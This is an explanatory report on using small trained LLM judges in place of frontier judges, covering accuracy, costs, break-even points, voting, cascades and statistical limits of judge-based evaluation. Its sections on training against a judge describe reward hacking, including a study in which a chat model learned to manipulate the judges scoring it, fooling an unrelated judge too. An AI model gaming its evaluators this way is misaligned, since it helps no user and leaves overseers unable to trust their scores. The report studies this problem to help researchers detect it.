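*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that continuously updates its judge. In each round, one model writes tasks, another attempts them, and the judge adapts to the latest version of the second model. The judge's average on RM-Bench rose from 92.6 to 94.0, with the largest gain in chat (3.7 points), so repeated updates need not damage a judge's general ability. However, RM-Bench is a fixed test, so the result does not show how well the judge kept up with the second model's changing answers.

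Regeneration also gets harder as models improve. A question yields a preference pair only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. In Singh and colleagues' data, Qwen2-7B produced usable pairs on 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions and the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B on only 34%, largely because Llama answered so many correctly every time. Developers then need harder questions with known solutions, which are scarcer. If the training data includes a teacher's reasoning, the teacher must also be able to judge the new answers. Singh and colleagues kept only pairs on which GPT-4o reached the right verdict at least once, so the training set left out the mistakes it always missed.

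*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that weaker judges became substantially more accurate when they were given a frontier model's reference answer with each question. A developer could therefore keep an old judge and update only the references. This suits training, where one reference can be used to judge many attempts at the same prompt. It is less convenient for a judge that constantly receives new questions, because each one requires a call to the frontier model.

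### The strong judge changes too

A trained judge that matches the best large model can fall behind as newer models improve, even if its own accuracy doesn't change. On JudgeBench, the Skywork-Reward-V2 judge built on Qwen3-8B closed only about 30% of the gap to Claude Opus 4.6, but by the same figures it improved by about four times as much as it needed to match GPT-4o. A developer who aimed to match GPT-4o in 2024 would have succeeded, but would now be far behind the best available judge.

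Newer small judges do better against the smaller current models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports on a 9B model trained to choose between options without writing any text. It scored 69% on JudgeBench and 73% on RewardBench 2, compared with 70% and 76% for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range. With a checklist of criteria, the 9B model beat Haiku on LLMBar by 81% to 74%. But its verdict flipped on almost 40% of JudgeBench pairs, and increasing the model size from 4B to 9B did not reduce this.

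The newest and largest model isn't always the best judge. In *RankJudge*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five proprietary judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, and the two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less often than the low-cost judges did. Those votes reflect taste rather than correctness, and the study's main conclusions rest on only 23 pairs of chatbots. Still, a small judge trained on human preferences may be less likely to be outperformed by new frontier models than one that looks for errors in maths.

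Developers also have little control over a strong judge that another company runs. The company can retire the model, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce, or the service can fail. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 coding cases, so the researchers had to leave it out of their main analysis. A small judge that developers run themselves stays the same until they change it.

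### Why training against a judge is a harder test

Tests such as JudgeBench measure how often a judge is right on existing answers. A model trained on a judge's scores produces new answers and is rewarded for those that score highly, so it tends to learn to produce answers that the judge scores too highly.

Suppose one in every hundred answers a model writes is a bad one that the judge gives top marks, and the judge scores the other 99 correctly. On a fixed test, this judge looks almost perfect. Now suppose developers sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The chance that the sample contains at least one misjudged answer is

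1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of answers. That is 8% for 8 answers, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. Training goes further, because it changes the model to write more answers like the ones that scored well. A mistake that affected one answer in a hundred can end up affecting nearly all of them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward hacking as a case where a judge scores answers unlike those it was trained on. The harder developers optimise against the judge, the more the answers differ from its training data. A newer model's answers also differ from that data, but they were not selected for fooling this particular judge.

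### Judges with and without reasoning as training signals

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, tested small judges in this role. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 to provide training labels for Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the Qwen3 judges learned to give only a score, while others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

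The researchers used these judges to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows the results alongside each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used for training | Agreement on fixed examples | Could it train a model to high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
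|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 86.0 | No |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed examples did not predict how well it worked for training. The 14B judge agreed more closely than the 4B reasoning judge, and more closely still with rubrics, but was worse for training. Chat models trained with judges that gave only a score earned nearly perfect scores from the small judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

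Reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning failed in the same way, and those that learned from shorter reasoning produced worse chat models. A 1.7B reasoning judge delayed the decline but did not stop it.

Even one of the successful models, a Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge, had learned to manipulate judges instead of helping the user. The researchers discovered this by reading more than 100 of its highly scored answers. The same answers fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, a popular test that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers tried several times to counter the manipulation by changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but none of the changes worked. The chat models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on such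 tests.

In this experiment, the small reasoning judges were similar enough to the strong judge that the same answers exploited both. Training with rewards from gpt-oss-120b itself would presumably not have solved the problem, since it also gave these answers high scores. Matching a strong judge is therefore not enough for a judge that supplies training rewards, and high scores from a second model are weak evidence that training worked. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends evaluating the trained model with independent tests and looking closely at answers with unusually high rewards.

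### Other evidence on judges as training signals

The advantage of reasoning judges may depend on how they learn to reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) found that judges that only gave an answer usually trained better models than judges that reasoned first. But its reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning, which also failed in the March study unless the judge had first learned to imitate the strong judge's reasoning. The October study also compared the models at their best points during training, which hides any later decline.

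A judge can remain reliable during training when the answers are easier to check. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26B judge to train a 1.7B model on maths problems. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the solution. The researchers adjusted these estimates beforehand using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Training raised the small model's accuracy on a maths test from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the known solutions (76.9%). Random rewards raised it by 0.7 points. The judge's probabilities were off by about seven points on average, half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same model, and there was no sign of reward hacking.

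These conditions were favourable. The judge had 15 times as many parameters as the model it was training, and came from the researchers' own company, FuturixAI. Training lasted 100 steps, while in the March study the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the Llama model began to climb steeply only after about 700. The judge was also less reliable on difficult problems. On those the small model mostly failed, it estimated that answers had an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

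## What the strategy costs and saves

Training a small judge costs money up front and saves a little on each judgement, so it saves money overall only if developers use the judge often enough. They first pay to generate, label and filter preference pairs, and to train and test the model. Later they pay to run and retrain it, and they have to deal with the effects of any mistakes that a strong judge would not have made.

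### What it costs to build a judge

For *JudgeLM*, Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 in 2023 for 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, or four cents each. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a preference pair at one to two cents when models both write and label it.

A judge trained on its own verdicts doesn't need a teacher model, but it still has to generate those verdicts. Wang and colleagues sampled about 1.5 million over five rounds for *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and Xu and colleagues sampled about ten million for FARE.

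Human checking costs far more. If people labelled about 100,000 pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, as their pace suggests, the labels would cost about $130,000 at the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues estimate. The true cost is probably higher because the annotators looked things up and ran code.

Training by imitation can be cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training an 8B judge on three passes through 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would take about 64 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. That comes to about $130 at $2 an hour, the rental price assumed here and in the calculations below. Reinforcement learning costs more because the judge writes many verdicts on each pair during training. A few weeks of an engineer's time would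 probably cost more than the labels and the training together.

### What each judgement costs

Companies that sell access to large models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. The table uses the standard rates from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and from OpenAI and Google Cloud, and assumes that a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500.

| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | One judgement | 100,000 judgements |
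|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 4.5 cents | $4,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 3.6 cents | $3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 1.8 cents | $1,800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | 1.8 cents | $1,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 0.9 cents | $900 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.9 cents | $900 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.045 cents | $45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.045 cents | $45 |

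Developers who can wait for their results pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same discount. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists 30% off if the developer can wait two hours and 40% off for eight hours. Prices can also rise. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled when a promotion ended on November 30, 2026.

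The amount of reasoning affects cost as much as the choice of model does. If Fable 5.2 generates 5,000 tokens before its verdict instead of 500, a judgement costs 21.6 cents.

Zhu and colleagues timed their small judges on 5,000 pairs, using eight A100s. The 7B judge took 3 minutes when it gave only scores and 50 minutes when it also explained them. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 0.016 cents per judgement without explanations and 0.27 cents with them. Newer chips and software should be faster, but idle time between jobs raises the real cost.

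Without explanations, the 7B judge costs about a hundredth as much as Opus 5.5 and about a third as much as Haiku 5.5. Adding explanations makes it six times as expensive as Haiku 5.5. The cheapest commercial models therefore leave much less financial reason to use a small judge, but accuracy can still justify one. The best 8B Skywork judge scored about ten points higher than Haiku 5.5 on JudgeBench and eight points higher on RewardBench 2, although the scores come from separate studies.

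### The break-even point

The number of judgements needed to recover the initial cost is

number of judgements = fixed cost ÷ saving per judgement

With a fixed cost of $4,000 and a saving of one cent per judgement, a developer breaks even after 400,000 judgements. If the small judge costs 0.016 cents per judgement, the developer breaks even after about 224,000 judgements when it replaces Opus 5.5 and nearly 14 million when it replaces Haiku 5.5.

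Testing one chatbot on 5,000 pairs in both orders takes 10,000 judgements, so 400,000 would cover 40 such tests. Training a model takes far more. Xu and colleagues used FARE to check answers against references while training a 7B model by reinforcement learning. Their run had 120 steps with batches of 1,024, which required at least 123,000 judgements. They compare it with another team's run of 700 steps with batches of 768, which required at least 538,000. A single training run can recover most or all of a $4,000 investment.

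A small judge can also be worth paying for even when there is a free alternative, such as a simple program that compares an answer's text with the reference. Xu and colleagues trained a model with FARE-20B as the checker, and it averaged 45.2 on six tests, 14% higher than with text matching. With FARE-8B, the improvement was 9%.

When developers buy labels from the strong judge they want to replace, each label costs as much as one of that judge's verdicts. The small judge therefore recovers the cost of 100,000 labels after slightly more than 100,000 judgements, whatever the price. Other fixed costs, such as staff time, take more judgements to recover when the strong judge's price falls, because each judgement saves less. Anthropic still lists the older Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, or 6.75 cents per judgement on the same assumptions. Recovering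 $4,000 in staff costs would take about 59,000 judgements at that price and 222,000 at the price of Opus 5.5.

### Retraining and extra mistakes

Small judges lose accuracy on newer models' answers, so developers may have to retrain them and pay part of the fixed cost repeatedly. If they retrain every three months at $4,000 each time, a saving of one cent per judgement covers the cost only if the judge makes at least 400,000 judgements a quarter, or about 4,400 a day. Later rounds should cost less than the first because developers can reuse the questions and the training code.

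Extra mistakes reduce the saving on each judgement:

number of judgements = fixed cost ÷ (saving per judgement − extra mistakes per judgement × cost of a mistake)

Suppose the small judge makes five more mistakes per hundred judgements than the strong one, and each mistake costs the developer 10 cents. The extra mistakes then cost half a cent per judgement, which halves the one-cent saving and doubles the break-even point to 800,000 judgements. If each mistake costs 20 cents, the extra mistakes cancel the whole saving and the small judge never pays for itself.

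On JudgeBench, the best 8B Skywork judge made about 16 more mistakes per hundred pairs than Claude Opus 4.6. If the smaller judge saves one cent per pair, it is worth using only if a mistake costs less than about six cents. On MT-Bench, even the untrained Qwen3-8B was only 3.8 points behind Opus 4.6, so the same saving is worthwhile if a mistake costs less than about 26 cents. Small judges are therefore much easier to justify for rating ordinary chat than for checking hard answers.

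A fixed cost per mistake is a simplification, since consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones.

### A larger base model, human labels or an existing judge

A developer could gain by buying fewer labels and training a larger model. In *JudgeLM*, a 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often than a 7B judge trained on 100,000. At four cents each, the labels for the 33B judge cost $140 instead of $4,000. Training the 33B judge should also take about a sixth of the computing power, since it has roughly five times as many parameters but learns from a twenty-ninth of the data.

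The 33B judge costs more to run. It took 15 minutes to judge the 5,000 pairs, five times as long as the 7B judge. The extra time adds 0.064 cents per judgement at $2 per chip-hour. The $3,860 saved on labels would cover this extra cost for about six million judgements. For most developers, the larger base model would have been both cheaper and more accurate.

The same $4,000 would buy about 3,100 human labels, or between 200,000 and 400,000 synthetic pairs. Human labels are often more useful for selecting and correcting synthetic pairs than as ordinary training data. Developers also need some for testing, because otherwise they can't tell how many more mistakes the small judge makes than the large one. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 human labels, which costs $1,300, is enough to measure its accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

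Further training an existing judge avoids most of the fixed cost. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B on another 15,000 pairs about code. At judging the quality of software tests, FARE-20B already scored 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B, the model it was trained from, and the extra training added 10.5 points. The new model beat gpt-oss-120B on average across three coding tasks. At one to two cents each, the extra pairs would cost $150 to $300.

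### Several votes per judgement

Developers can also ask a judge for several verdicts on the same pair and take the majority. This raises accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets right and lowers it on pairs it usually gets wrong. If the verdicts are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 31 verdicts is right about 87% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 13% of the time.

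Most of the gains are small. With 32 votes, the self-taught 70B judge improved from 88.3 to 88.7 on RewardBench and from 78.9 to 79.5 on MT-Bench. Its reasoning score rose by 1.5 points, but its other category scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues credit the 88.7 to the fifth-round judge in their table but to the third-round judge in their text. If the text is right, the gain may have been 1.2 points, because the third-round judge scored 87.5 with a single verdict.

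Xu and colleagues found that using 32 votes gave mixed results on the part of PPE with checkable answers. FARE-20B gained up to 3.3 points on the exam questions from MMLU-Pro, but on coding problems FARE-8B fell from 55.7 to 54.9 and FARE-20B from 59.3 to 57.3. Presumably, on many of the coding pairs where a judge's verdict varied from vote to vote, it was wrong more often than right.

Choosing which votes to count can help more than counting them all. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge, improved from 59.8 to 63.2 across the same tests when a second model assessed its 32 judgements to choose which to count. The 70B *J1* judge gained only 0.8 points from ordinary voting.

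Voting can also cost nearly as much as using a better judge. At Haiku 5.5's prices, 32 separate verdicts cost 1.4 cents, while one verdict from Opus 5.5 costs 1.8 cents. Developers can reduce the cost by collecting more votes only for pairs where the first few verdicts disagree.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

With CascadedEval, Huang and colleagues used a small judge on every case and paid for GPT-4 to re-judge only the half on which the small judge was least confident.

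The confidence measure uses the probabilities the judge gave to possible next tokens as it wrote. The more the probability is spread across tokens, the less confident the judge is. The measure averages this uncertainty over the whole output and subtracts the same figure for the base model, to isolate the confidence that came from judge training.

| Judge | Alone | With the less confident half sent to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Gap closed |
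|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 85% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 83% |

The scores are averages over four tests. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have closed about 50% of the gap, so the confidence measure was useful. On one human-labelled test, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half it was more confident about, compared with 67.5% of a random half. Subtracting the base model's uncertainty made little difference on average, and on a safety test the measure worked better without this step. On one test, accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly as more cases went to GPT-4.

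The cost per judgement becomes

small judge's cost + share of cases passed on × strong judge's cost

If the small judge passes half the cases to Opus 5.5 as the strong judge, the average cost per judgement is about 0.92 cents. The saving falls to 0.88 cents per judgement, so recovering $4,000 takes about 450,000 judgements, compared with 224,000 if the small judge decides every case. That is a reasonable price for most of the strong judge's accuracy, provided the developer has enough cases.

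The method works best when a judge has low confidence in the verdicts it gets wrong. A judge that has learned to favour long answers may be confident even when that preference leads it to the wrong verdict. Developers could look for such errors by also sending the strong judge a small random sample of the confident cases.

### How many true labels a judge can replace

Many developers want a judge mainly to measure how good a new model is, but even an accurate judge can rank models wrongly if they use its verdicts directly. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and ten more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it gives a model a point only for the same wrong answer. The judge therefore gives A a score of 90 and B a score of 85, although B is better.

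Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on questions with two possible answers, this reversal happens whenever the compared models correctly answer every question the judge answers correctly. They also found that the order of the top ten models changed considerably when Llama-3-70B, which gets 79% of the MMLU exam questions right, supplied the answer key.

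A developer can correct the judge with a small number of true labels. The estimator has the form

estimated score = T + λ × (J_all − J_checked)

T is the model's score on the checked answers, which have true labels. J_checked is the score the judge gives the model on those answers, J_all is the score it gives on a much larger set of other answers, and λ controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose a model is right on 91% of 1,000 checked answers. The judge accepts 82% of these, but only 80% of 100,000 others. The checked questions were apparently a little too easy, so the estimate should come down. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 91 + 0.5 × (80 − 82) = 90%.

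The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the bias affects J_all and J_checked equally and cancels out. The judge makes the estimate more precise, so fewer true labels are needed. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can replace at most half of the true labels, however many verdicts it gives.

The argument runs as follows:

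1. Judge verdicts help only as far as they predict the true labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best λ, they are equivalent to multiplying the number of true labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses the same verdicts and labels, so a cleverer correction would not help.
2. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model, ρ² is at most 0.5. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, its mistakes must then be correct answers that it rejects, so at most half of its rejections are right.
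3. Setting ρ² to 0.5 gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. The table shows three judges that each grade 90% of a model's answers correctly, when the model answers correctly 90% of the time.

| Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | ρ² | True labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.44 | 556 |
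| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 802 |
| 0 | 100 | None | 1,000 |

The third judge accepts everything, so it saves nothing despite being right 90% of the time. Even the best of the three saves only 444 labels, worth $577 at $1.30 each. A developer who spent $4,000 on that judge would have to evaluate seven models before the saved labels covered the cost.

The measured savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, judge verdicts multiplied the value of the true labels by less than two in every case but one, and often by much less. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded two for the weaker Llama-3-70B but stayed below two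 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit rises when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each true label can be as useful as up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. A small judge could be more accurate than the model on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues also exempt tasks with abundant data for training a specialised judge, which synthetic preference data is meant to provide. The limit still applies unless that training makes the judge more accurate than the model.

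Sharing true labels between models is another way to save money, but it is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a correction that measures a judge's error rates once and applies them to every model. It divides by

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a small J magnifies any difference in the judge's performance between models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen2.5-7B. In one of the biology comparisons, sharing labels between models produced a confident but wrong verdict on which model was better. In maths, the same judge's values were 0.64 and 0.67, and sharing was much safer. Developers need some true labels for each model's answers to check whether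 sharing is safe, which uses up part of the saving.

The theorem concerns a model's average score on randomly sampled questions with right-or-wrong labels. It does not limit how useful a judge can be for filtering training data or picking the best of several answers. Those tasks require the judge to sort individual answers, and a developer can measure the benefit directly by testing the resulting model or the chosen answers.
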